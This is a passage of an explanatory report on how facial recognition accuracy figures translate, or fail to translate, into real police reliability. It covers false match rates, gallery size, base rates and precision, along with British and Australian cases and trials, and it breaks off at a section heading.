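# Why laboratory accuracy overstates field reliability when people act on automated matches

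## How automated matching works and what its accuracy figures mean

Automated matching uses software to compare an image of an unidentified person or vehicle, such as a face on a security video, a fingerprint from a crime scene or the licence plate of a passing car, with records of known people or vehicles. Police use it to identify suspects, border agencies to check travellers, and casinos to spot known cheats at the door. According to Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, at least 3,750 American state and local police agencies report using face recognition, as do 20 federal agencies.

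The software scores very well in tests, the best known of which come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the best algorithms searched for people among 12 million others, using good portrait photographs, and failed to rank the right person first in just over one search in a thousand. Yet the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), a complaint in a federal lawsuit against several police bodies, counts fifteen publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false face match.

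These facts are consistent. The test measured only the software, mostly on photographs taken for identification. An arrest also depends on a camera, a reviewer, often a witness, and an officer who decides how much checking is enough.

### One search, step by step

Suppose a shop's security camera records a thief whom nobody recognises, and an operator searches a still from the video against a database of known people. The still is the *probe image*, the term for the picture or print of an unknown person used in a search. The database is the *gallery*, which in police work often consists of mugshots or driving-licence photographs.

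The software finds the face in the probe image, aligns it, and passes it through a neural network that turns it into a string of numbers called a *template*. It then compares this template with the template of each gallery photograph and gives each pair a *similarity score*, which measures how alike the two are. A *mated pair* is two images of the same person, and a *non-mated pair* is two images of different people. Mated and non-mated pairs produce distinct distributions of scores, with mated pairs generally scoring higher (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026, *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*).

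Scores for photographs of the same person overlap with scores for photographs of different people. Twins and siblings can score as high as two photographs of one person, and a bad photograph can make one person's images score as low as those of two different people. NIST found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first, but with a score so low that true and false matches were indistinguishable without human judgement.

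The *threshold* is the similarity score above which the system reports a match, and the *false match rate* is the share of non-mated pairs that score above it. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother, the NIST computer scientist who administers the face tests, describes the threshold as a policy choice by the system's owner. Raising it reduces false matches but also misses more true ones.

A phone that unlocks for its owner performs a one-to-one check, and so does a border gate that compares a traveller with a passport photograph. Each compares one probe with one reference image, so there is only one opportunity for a false match. A police search is one-to-many, which means the software compares the probe with everyone in the gallery, and each comparison is another opportunity for a false match. Edakoth and colleagues point out that a one-to-many search needs a higher threshold than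 a one-to-one check to give the same protection against false positives.

Operators can set up a one-to-many search in two ways. They can set a threshold, so that the system returns only gallery images that score above it, and sometimes none. Or they can have the system return a fixed number of the highest-scoring images, however low the scores. In both cases, the ranked images that a person reviews are called a *candidate list*. NIST describes the fixed-length list as the usual arrangement for crime-scene photographs, with a person reviewing the results every time.

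A list without a threshold always puts someone first, even when the system is working correctly. If the thief is in the gallery, that person is probably the thief. If not, first place goes to whoever resembles the thief most. This is a *lookalike*, an innocent person whom a search returns because of such a resemblance. The *false positive identification rate* measures this kind of error. It is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that still return at least one match above the threshold. NIST puts the rate at 100% for fixed-length lists, because their threshold is in effect zero.

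A threshold protects against false matches only if the operator does not lower it. Grother gives the example of Clearview AI, whose tool lets police search images scraped from public websites. In his example, a search at a threshold of 45 returns nothing, but the operator can then lower the threshold to 42 and get two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8.

### Why a "93% match" is not a 93% chance

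A similarity score measures how close two templates are, on a scale that the developer chose. Some systems show it as a percentage, others as a number from zero to 1,000 or on another scale. An officer who sees "93%", a figure that came up in the arrest of Robert Dillon in Florida, may misread it as a 93% chance that the two images show the same person.

Grother gives an example using two photographs of John Lennon from different years. A recent algorithm from the company Idemia gave the pair a score of 6,803.72, and one from Paravision gave it 0.4118. Both were strong matches, since fewer than one in two million non-mated pairs (photographs of two different people) would score as high on either system. An algorithm from 2014 gave the same photographs 2,521 but failed to match them, because 48% of non-mated pairs reached that score. A second 2014 algorithm also failed to match them, though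 its score of 0.562 was higher than Paravision's.

A score means little until someone has measured how often non-mated pairs, which are samples from two different people, reach it. Even then, the score is not the probability that both samples came from the same person. If only one non-mated pair in a million scores as high as the pair on the screen, then a given stranger has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring that high. The chance that a person who scored that high is a stranger is a different quantity, which depends on how many strangers the software compared and on whether the culprit was in the gallery.

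NIST notes that face algorithms are not built to rule people out, because a low score can come from two different faces or from a poor image of the same face.

### What a larger gallery does

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the standard formula for a search that consists of many one-to-one comparisons. A person who is not in the gallery escapes a false match only if every comparison stays below the threshold. With N people in the gallery, and treating the comparisons as independent:

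false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − false match rate)ᴺ

When N times the false match rate is far below one, it approximates the chance that someone who isn't in a gallery of N people will falsely match somebody in it. Grother applies this to a casino that checks visitors against a gallery of 500 known cheats, at a false match rate of one in a million. Each innocent visitor has about a one in 2,000 chance of matching somebody, so with 10,000 visitors a day, the casino can expect five false matches a day.

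Apple also claims a false match rate of roughly one in a million for unlocking a phone with Face ID. At that rate, a single search of a gallery of 10 million people produces an average of 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10 false matches. In the table, the false match rate stays at one in a million and only the size of the gallery changes.

| People in the gallery | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
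|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 500 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

If the culprit is in the gallery of 10 million and scores above the threshold, the reviewer sees about eleven candidates, ten of them innocent. For only one search in a thousand to return any false match, the false match rate would have to be one in ten billion.

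The formula is a guide with known exceptions. According to NIST, most search algorithms work through the gallery in this way, but a significant minority do not, and some keep the false positive identification rate roughly constant as the gallery grows. For those exceptions, the rate can only be measured by testing one-to-many searches directly.

The false match rate also varies with the people in the images. For one 2023 algorithm at a fixed threshold, Grother reports about one false match in 16,000 comparisons among Polish men aged 20 to 35, and about one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. NIST's fuller version of the formula therefore multiplies the number of gallery members in each demographic group by the false match rate against that group, then adds the results. In Grother's worked example, false matches occur only within each group, and the gallery holds 20,000 people from a group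 with a false match rate of one in 100,000 and 80,000 from a group with a rate of one in 10 million. A thousand searches of people from the smaller group yield 200 false positives, compared with eight for the larger group.

Image quality also affects accuracy, but its effects are hard to predict. Grother shows a face of 32 by 24 pixels that scored high against a different person, and reports that turning the head raises both false matches and misses. When Cuellar and colleagues degraded computer-generated faces and searched them against a gallery of 167, false positives were most common near the original quality and fell as the images got worse, while misses rose. Their gallery was tiny and they tested one open-source algorithm, so this is weak evidence that bad images are safe. The difference between these findings is a good reason not to apply error rates from clean photographs to camera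 stills.

### Several meanings of "99% accurate"

Grother told GCN (2018), a magazine on government technology, that accuracy cannot be stated as a single percentage. The usual practice is to plot the rate of false matches against the rate of missed true matches. Trade headlines tend to give one number. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) credited the company NEC with identifying people correctly 99.85% of the time. That figure is a *hit rate*, the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that return the right person. It excludes searches for people outside the gallery, one in a thousand of which would return a false positive at the threshold used.

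A hit rate also depends on how many of the listed candidates count. In NIST's 2019 test, one Microsoft algorithm failed to rank the right person first in 0.25% of searches and failed to rank them in the top fifty in 0.06%. Its accuracy was therefore 99.75% or 99.94%, depending on the measure, but the higher figure holds in practice only if a reviewer can pick the right face out of fifty.

The choice of photographs can make a larger difference. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that 233 of 503 algorithms exceeded 99% accuracy when comparing a carefully posed photograph with a visa photograph, but none did when comparing an unposed photograph with one from a kiosk. NIST reports fingerprint searches with the same pair of error rates, so they raise the same questions.

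An officer who has a match most needs to know the *precision*, the share of reported matches that are correct, and none of these figures measures it. Precision depends on the *base rate*, meaning how common true targets are among the people or searches in question.

precision = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [(base rate × hit rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false positive rate)]

The top line counts correct matches, and the bottom line adds the false ones. In a search, the false positive rate here is the false positive identification rate. Return to the casino and suppose that two of the day's 10,000 visitors are in the gallery and that the hit rate is 99%. The system reports about two cheats and five innocent people, so its precision is about 28%. The same day's work supports all of these percentages:

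| What "accuracy" might mean | Result |
|---|---|
| Non-mated pairs that stay below the threshold | 99.9999% |
| Visitors outside the gallery who match nobody | 99.95% |
| Visitors, of either kind, whom the system classifies correctly | 99.95% |
| Cheats in the gallery whom the system recognises | 99% |
| Reported matches that are correct | 28% |

If 100 of the visitors were in the gallery instead of two, precision would rise to about 95% with no change to the software. The same calculation applies when police scan crowds for wanted people, but with far more faces.

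A police search without a threshold produces more false candidates than one with a threshold, because it always returns a first-place candidate, even when the culprit is not in the gallery. The share of first-place candidates who are the culprit is the base rate (how often the culprit is in the gallery) times the hit rate (how often the algorithm then ranks the culprit first). If the culprit is in the gallery in half of all searches, about half of the first-place candidates are innocent, even with a perfect algorithm. While a case is unsolved, the officer generally cannot tell whether the culprit is in the gallery.

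### From a match to an arrest

NIST's 2019 test evaluated algorithms only up to the candidate list and did not measure human accuracy. For police work, Grother treats the algorithm and the human as one system, whose false alarm rate depends on both.

After the search, a *reviewer* looks at the machine's match and accepts or rejects it. An *examiner* is a trained forensic specialist. Either may be influenced by an answer already on the screen. Psychologists call the influence of an earlier answer on a later judgement *anchoring*, or *automation bias* when the answer came from a machine. Cuellar and colleagues cite a media investigation in which some officers treated face recognition results as definitive, with one unverified match described as a "100% match".

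Police may next show the candidate's photograph to a witness, usually among photographs of other people. The search selected the candidate for resembling the culprit, so a witness who chooses that face may be responding to the same resemblance. Corroboration requires *independent evidence*, meaning evidence of identity that comes from neither the match nor the resemblance that produced it, such as a record placing the suspect's phone or car near the scene. Finally, an officer who wants a warrant presents the case to a judge, who must rely largely on what the officer chose to include.

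The cases follow that path. British police searches and live scanning in London come first because their problems start with the images and the rarity of targets. Experiments on reviewers and the FBI's mistaken fingerprint match to Brandon Mayfield concern human checking. Detroit's photo lineups add the role of the witness, and the main issues in Robert Dillon's arrest are corroboration and the warrant.

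## Britain's police face database: from test score to wrong arrest

NIST's one-to-many tests mostly use good photographs. The US Department of Homeland Security, which runs American border checks, supplied some of the images for a later edition (NIST, 2021). The tests also stop at the candidate list. A police search often starts from a worse image and ends with a person's decision, and both differences can add errors.

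### Poor images, for software and for people

Police often search with stills that are blurred, badly lit or show a face from the side. To study these defects one at a time, Cuellar and colleagues generated 50,000 faces and used a second program to label them by race and sex. In each run, they searched a gallery of 167 faces with 167 probe images, about half of which showed faces not in the gallery. They repeated the experiment 256 times while varying contrast, brightness, motion blur, resolution or the angle of the head.

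Blur and low resolution caused the most misses. False positives generally became less common as image quality fell, but low contrast or too much brightness could produce many of them. Even so, the highest false positive rate was about one-twentieth of the highest miss rate.

The errors also differed by group. Black faces, especially Black women's, tended to produce more false positives, and white men's faces often produced the fewest. As image quality fell, this gap narrowed but the gap in misses widened. Asian and Black women were generally missed more often. The study shows these differences as curves and gives no rate for each group. It also varied only one factor at a time, whereas a real still may be dark, blurred and taken from above all at once.

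A poor image is a problem for the reviewer too. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) showed 100 untrained students and university staff 320 pairs of men's mugshots. They kept one photograph in each pair sharp and shrank the other until 5 to 30 pixels separated the pupils, then enlarged it again. Half the pairs showed different men whom a matching algorithm had scored as very alike, the kind of pair a reviewer sees when checking a candidate list. Participants had 15 seconds to choose an answer between "no" and "yes", and could answer "unsure". The researchers then ran the algorithm on the same pairs.

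| Pixels between pupils | People correct, all pairs | People correct, pairs of different men | People's certainty | Algorithm correct, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 68.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 62.5% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 57.4% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 42.7% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Accuracy could fall below half because "unsure" counted as wrong. The participants were untrained and the pairs were deliberately hard, so a police operator might do better. More worryingly, when resolution dropped from 30 to 10 pixels, accuracy fell by more than 15 percentage points but certainty fell by only about two, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether an image was good enough to judge. The algorithm also did far better than the participants at every resolution except the lowest, which is a problem for any system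 that relies on people to catch the software's mistakes.

### Testing the police search tool

British police rely on people to check automated face matches. According to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home office, Britain's interior ministry, police make about 25,000 face searches a month in the Police National Database, an intelligence system shared by forces across the UK. The gallery holds about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain. A trained operator reviews the candidates and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who looks again. Official policy treats the result as intelligence, not evidence, and requires officers to look for corroboration before they act.

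Police use the search tool much more than they did in its early years. Wilding (2026), in *The rise of facial recognition policing*, counts 3,360 searches in 2014, nearly 20,000 in 2021 and, after an upgrade to the algorithm that year, 85,000 in 2022.

The Home Office commissioned a test of the current software, made by the German company Cognitec, and published the results in December 2025. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, describes the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were police cadets or people from acting and extras agencies. Some images imitated custody photographs, and others were selfies or pictures taken indoors and outdoors with a phone or camera. Lighting varied and hats were allowed, but photographers retook blurred pictures. The final images had about 200 pixels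 between the eyes, compared with 30 in the sharpest reduced images in Merino and colleagues' experiment.

The gallery contained one custody-style photograph of each volunteer and about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in this gallery. Without a threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 searches and second in two. It could not process the remaining image.

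That is a hit rate of 99.91%. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches with the searched person's photograph removed, and found large differences between ethnic groups in the false positive identification rate:

| Threshold | Hit rate, everyone | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
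| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

Women and younger people also had higher false match rates. At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the gallery returned a false match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a white woman. At 0.70, the figures were 71.6% and 14.9%. The differences at 0.85 were not statistically significant.

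Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test, but it also removed more true matches in some groups than in others. The hit rate at that setting was 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people, so the software was most likely to miss a Black suspect.

A false match harms the person in the gallery and may benefit the unknown person in the probe image. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so who police search for largely determines who is at risk. The National Physical Laboratory estimated this effect by weighting its searches to match the ethnicity and sex of people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men made up 27% of the false candidates ranked first but only about 7% of the arrests used in the weighting. White men made up 29% of those false candidates and 69% of the arrests.

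These proportions come from a gallery with equal numbers of photographs from six groups, three ethnicities for each sex. If the real database resembles the arrest figures, it holds many more white men, so a search for a white man has more chances to match the wrong person. The gap between groups could therefore be smaller in practice than in the test.

False matches could be much more common in the real gallery, which is about a hundred times the size of the test gallery. Under the standard formula for one-to-many searches, a false positive identification rate of 2.7% in a gallery of 180,000 becomes about 94% in a gallery of 19 million. At a threshold of 0.85, the rate would rise from 0.2% to roughly 19%. These figures are not estimates of the database's actual error rate, because some algorithms do not follow the formula and poor probe images often score lower than the test images did. They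 show why a threshold that looks safe in a small gallery may not be safe in a national one.

The real gallery also contains worse photographs. Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland* reports that a joint inspection found Police Scotland's custody images were below the recommended minimum size. Further compression had left them unsuitable for face searches in the national database.

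Police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the company already sold version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the outlet that its upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. The laboratory's results apply to the version police had and may understate the newer version's performance.

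### How police chose the threshold

Police leaders knew about the unequal error rates well before the public did. Wilding and Boffey reconstruct police leaders' decisions in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the UK. Home Office tests in 2022 had found that the upgraded algorithm returned seven times as many correct matches as its predecessor, but produced more false positives for women than for men. Its performance also varied between racial groups.

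In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the National Physical Laboratory had found higher rates of incorrect matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the differences between groups. Forces then complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

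The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. At the current 25,000 searches a month, that would mean a drop from 14,000 searches with a possible match to 3,500. The council's documents describe a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and forces complained that a once effective tactic now returned little of use.

How much the police lost under the higher threshold depends on how many of the missing leads were correct. Suppose the software performed the same on police images as on the laboratory's, the higher threshold was no stricter than 0.90, and the percentages count what the software returned. The higher threshold would then have kept at least 92% of the true matches. It left possible matches in 14 of every 100 searches, so at the lower threshold no more than about 15 in 100 could have contained a true match. The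 other 41 searches that returned possible matches would have returned only false ones.

The first of those assumptions is doubtful. A blurred still of the right person can easily score below a threshold that a sharp photograph would pass, so some of the missing leads probably pointed to the right person. The laboratory warns that police may need to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images. The fall from 56% to 14% measures only how much material the system gave investigators. To weigh the loss against the benefit, the council would also need to know how many leads proved correct at each setting, and for which groups.

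The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, but the Home Office summary gives a hit rate of over 99% at the police's setting. In the laboratory's results, the hit rate was 97.4% at a threshold of 0.85 and reached 99% only at 0.80. If the Home Office took its figure from those results, police were using a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. The summary mentions the problem only as one arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

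Outside regulators had little chance to object. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, learned of the bias only a week before it responded in public, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), which called the delay disappointing.

Forces defended the lower threshold by saying that people, not software, decide whom to arrest. The Home Office also relies on human review, saying that visual checks by a trained operator and an investigating officer reduce the risk of pursuing the wrong person, and that police have reissued their training and guidance. It has also bought a new algorithm that can run at settings with no significant difference between groups, and planned to begin operational tests in early 2026. The laboratory did not test the human checks, so its results could not show whether they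 work.

As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database. But the elected commissioners who oversee police forces said that the absence of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design".

### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer of South Asian heritage, was in the gallery because police had kept his photograph from a mistaken arrest in 2021. He was a student in Portsmouth at the time, and police arrested him as a suspect after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge.

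More than four years later, Thames Valley Police were investigating a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes. They ran a face search using security footage of the burglar, and it returned Choudhury's custody image. Wilding and Booth's *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that officers then compared the images themselves and decided that he was the man in the footage. The force asked police in Hampshire, where he lived, to arrest him.

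In January 2026, two officers came to the house in Southampton that Choudhury, then 26, shared with his parents. He was working from home, and he told Wilding that he had assumed they wanted footage from his video doorbell. He had never been to Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away, and he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. The officers handcuffed him and took him into custody anyway.

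Choudhury waited there for almost ten hours, until officers from Thames Valley arrived to question him. They showed him a picture of the suspect. He says he asked whether it looked anything like him, and that officers laughed. By his account, the interviewing officers said they had realised he wasn't the suspect when they compared the footage with his picture. Police released him at about two in the morning.

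Choudhury, who has a beard, describes the man in the footage as about 18, with lighter skin, a bigger nose, smaller lips and no facial hair. The only similarity he saw was curly hair. He is suing the police, so he is not a neutral source, but the interviewing officers' reported reaction and his release the same night fit his description.

About a week later, after he complained, he learned that a face search had led to his arrest. Thames Valley Police wrote to him that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". An officer added that there was no need to raise the case as a lesson for the wider organisation, because the technology was already under review. A spokesperson apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying officers had based it on their own visual assessment and that racial profiling had played no part.

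### The software's error and the officers' errors

The software returned an innocent man who bore some resemblance to the burglar. Such errors are ordinary in a gallery of 19 million people, and the rules for using the database exist because they will happen. Choudhury's ethnicity may have made the error more likely. In the laboratory's test at a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate was 5.3% for Asian men and zero for white men. Those rates cannot establish that bias caused this particular match, because so large a gallery will contain some lookalikes from any group. No one can judge whether a stricter threshold would have prevented the match without knowing his score and the threshold police used.

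The officers' first error was to accept the match. They had the footage and Choudhury's custody image, the same kind of material that reportedly persuaded their colleagues hours later that he was the wrong man. If the arrest rested on the officers' own assessment, as the force maintains, software bias explains why they were looking at his photograph but not why they decided it showed the burglar.

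Their assessment was also a weak check on the software, because the search had already picked Choudhury out of millions of people for the same resemblance they were judging. Checks by two officers in turn would have had the same problem, and people are often poor at telling lookalikes apart.

The police's next error was to arrest him before checking the match against any other evidence. *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, by his solicitor, Gould, lists several warning signs that were available to them. Choudhury lived 100 miles from the crime and had no convictions, and his photograph was more than four years old. These facts don't clear him, since burglars can travel and some have no record, but they were good reasons to look for evidence that he had been in Milton Keynes, such as phone or travel records. Once he had mentioned his work meetings, the police could also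 check his alibi with his colleagues. No public account of the case mentions any evidence against him besides the likeness.

In another British case, South Wales Police arrested a Black man over stalking offences after he appeared 32nd on a list of suggested matches, and held him for 13 hours. The force later paid him damages. The software had ranked 31 other candidates as closer to the suspect, so a person, not the software, singled him out. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software ranked every correct match it found first or second. A candidate in 32nd place would be very unlikely to be the culprit if the police's probe image were as good as those in the test, and officers had even less basis for choosing him if it were much worse.

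In November 2026, Britain's police inspectorate reported similar failings in other investigations. Some investigators did not know that a search result was intelligence and not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Some did too little to corroborate a possible match before acting on it, and in a small number of cases officers relied so heavily on the search that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that users had submitted probe images that were blurred or contained several faces.

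Forces had also kept custody images they should have deleted, which leaves people open to false matches years after police have dropped the case against them. Police took another mugshot of Choudhury at his second arrest, and he fears it will lead to a third arrest.

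## Live face scanning of crowds in London

Live facial recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a list of people police already want to find, whereas a search of the national database starts with a crime and a picture of an unknown suspect. Almost none of the passers-by are on the police list, so even a very low error rate can produce as many false matches as true ones.

### From camera to stop

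The Metropolitan Police point cameras at a small area, usually from a van in a busy street, and stream the faces of passers-by to the matching software. The software compares each face, the probe image, with a gallery called a *watchlist*, which holds images of people police are looking for. When a pair scores above the threshold, the system sends officers an *alert* showing both images. An officer compares them and decides whether colleagues nearby should stop the passer-by and check who they are.

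The system immediately deletes a passer-by's biometric data if no match scores above the threshold, according to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) of a challenge to the force's policy. The policy allows scanning in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and critical sites, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will appear.

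### Why rare targets lower precision

Suppose 100,000 people walk past the cameras and ten of them are on the watchlist. The software has a hit rate of 90%, so it flags nine of the ten. It also produces one false alert for every 10,000 other people, or about ten in total. Precision is therefore 9 ÷ 19, so an officer who receives an alert has about a 47% chance of finding the right person.

The next table keeps the hit rate at 90% and changes the other two numbers.

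| Wanted people per 100,000 | Precision at 1 false alert per 1,000 | Precision at 1 per 10,000 | Precision at 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 10 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 100 | 47% | 90% | 99% |

Ten times as many wanted people in the crowd improves precision as much as a tenfold cut in the false alert rate. Neither matters more than the other, because what counts is the ratio between them. When targets are rare:

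correct alerts ÷ false alerts ≈ (base rate × hit rate) ÷ false alert rate

The hit rate affects precision much less. Even if the software in the example flagged all ten wanted people, precision would rise only from 47% to 50%.

Police can lower the false alert rate with better software or a higher threshold. The base rate varies widely, depending on who they put on the list and where they park the van. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 15 alerts from about 7,200 faces at Lewisham's clock tower on 13 May, and one alert from about 28,200 faces in Leicester Square on 6 August. Police counted all 16 as correct. Lewisham produced almost 60 times as many alerts per face scanned as Leicester Square.

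A longer watchlist tends to produce more correct alerts, because more people in the crowd are likely to be on it, and more false ones, because the face of each person not on it is compared with more entries. If the people added are as likely to walk past as those already listed, both kinds of alert grow in about the same proportion and precision does not improve.

When a crowd contains no targets, every alert is false and precision is zero, however good the software is. The British Transport Police came close to this situation in a trial at London stations. By June 2026 they had scanned over 330,000 faces and received one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against live scanning (*1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*, 2026). By the end of the trial they had scanned more than half a million faces,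 still with one false alert and no arrests (Carter, *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*, 2026).

### Two ways of counting the early trials

The Metropolitan Police ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019. Two University of Essex researchers observed the last six, sitting with officers in the control rooms and following what happened to each alert. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, analysed 42 alerts. Officers rejected 16 after looking at the images and tried to stop the person in the other 26, but lost four people in the crowd. Identity checks on the 22 people they stopped showed that 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

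Those 42 alerts support several error rates:

| What is counted | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that police did not verify as correct | 34 of 42 | 81% |
| Stops in which police had the wrong person | 14 of 22 | 64% |
| Alerts that officers rejected from the images | 16 of 42 | 38% |

Other evaluators divide the false alerts by the number of faces scanned, which gives a far lower rate because cameras scan thousands of faces an hour. Suppose the six trials scanned 50,000 faces and all 16 rejected alerts were false, bringing the total number of false alerts to 30. The rate would then be 0.06%, or about one false alert for every 1,700 faces.

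Both calculations can be right, since they divide the same errors by different totals. Someone deciding whether to walk past the van needs the rate per face, which is the chance that the system will wrongly flag a passer-by. An officer about to stop someone needs the rate per alert, because the system has already flagged that person. A force that quotes only the rate per face leaves out what its officers most need to know. The rate per alert doesn't show how few people the errors affect, so a critic's account is also incomplete if it gives only that rate.

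Another problem with the 81% figure is that nobody checked the person's identity in 20 of the 34 cases counted as errors. Tony Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that four in five people identified as possible suspects were innocent and that the force had attacked the findings. But Fussey and Murray themselves warn against concluding that the software was right only eight times. Their data put the share of false alerts between 33%, if every unchecked alert was correct, and 81%, if none was. The truth is probably near the top of that range, because officers rejected 16 of the 20 unchecked alerts, and they often reject an alert for an obvious mismatch in age or sex. If all 16 rejections were right, at least 71% of the alerts were false.

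### The 2026 figures from London and Western Australia

The software has improved greatly since those trials. False alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. Better algorithms and cameras are a likelier explanation than longer watchlists, and Fussey and Murray recorded upgrades to the algorithms and cameras during the trials. Watchlists held between 306 and 2,401 people in the six observed trials and have since grown to around 18,000, but a longer list alone would not lower the share of alerts that are false.

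Western Australia's police ran a five-month trial of live facial recognition in 2026, with 100 deployments at 43 locations. The table compares the results in the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* with London totals summed from the 295 deployments in the Metropolitan Police record. A few rows in that record are inconsistent, so the London totals may be off by a handful of alerts. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* gives the size of the Australian watchlist.

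| | London, 6 January to 16 October | Western Australia, 22 June to 31 October |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 4,646,590 (estimate) | 1,380,882 |
| People on the watchlist | mostly 17,000 to 18,700 | about 4,000 |
| Alerts | 2,878 | 292 |
| Alerts that police counted as false | 17 | 9 |
| False alerts per face scanned | 1 in 273,000 | 1 in 153,000 |
| False alerts as a share of alerts | 0.6% | 3.1% |
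| Arrests | 1,496 | 122 |

Per face scanned, London's system produced about seven times as many correct alerts as the worked example and about 1/27 as many false ones. Together, these differences raise precision (the share of alerts that are correct) from 47% in the example to 99.4% in London, if the police count is right.

The Western Australian force publishes only a per-face error rate, 0.00065%, which it says reflects "a high level of system accuracy". About one in 32 of the system's alerts was wrong, five times London's rate. Most of that gap comes from the base rate. Per face scanned, the Australian system produced less than twice as many false alerts as London's, but London's cameras found people on the watchlist three times as often.

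The Perth Royal Show, an annual fair, had an even lower base rate. Police scanned 223,749 faces there and received 15 alerts, about one for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,700 across the whole trial. At the trial's average false alert rate, a crowd of that size would produce one or two false alerts, about a tenth of the 15. The force does not say how many of the 15 were false.

### The stop of Shaun Thompson

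On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge flagged Shaun Thompson, a Black man who volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that supports young people in areas affected by violence. The software had matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped and questioned him and asked him to prove his identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. South East Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes even though he showed them identity documents.

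Brothers often look alike, so the average false alert rate is a poor measure of Thompson's own risk. Most Londoners could walk past the cameras for years without triggering an alert, but a man who closely resembles a brother on the watchlist may trigger one whenever he passes, for as long as the brother's picture stays there. The officer who reviews the alert then has to use two photographs to tell the brothers apart.

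Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in the High Court. They argued that it left officers too much freedom to decide where, why and against whom to use live scanning, and so breached rights to privacy, expression and assembly. On 21 April 2026 the court unanimously dismissed the claim. It held that the policy's rules on permitted uses, locations, watchlists and authorisation were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The claimants planned to appeal (Starkey, 2026, *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition thrown out*).

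The judges considered only the policy of September 2024, which the force adopted seven months after it stopped Thompson. They said the merits of the technology were not their concern, and the ruling did not settle whether the system is accurate enough or whether officers treated Thompson properly. The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it breached the police's equality duty. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, says this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

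### Who decides that an alert was correct

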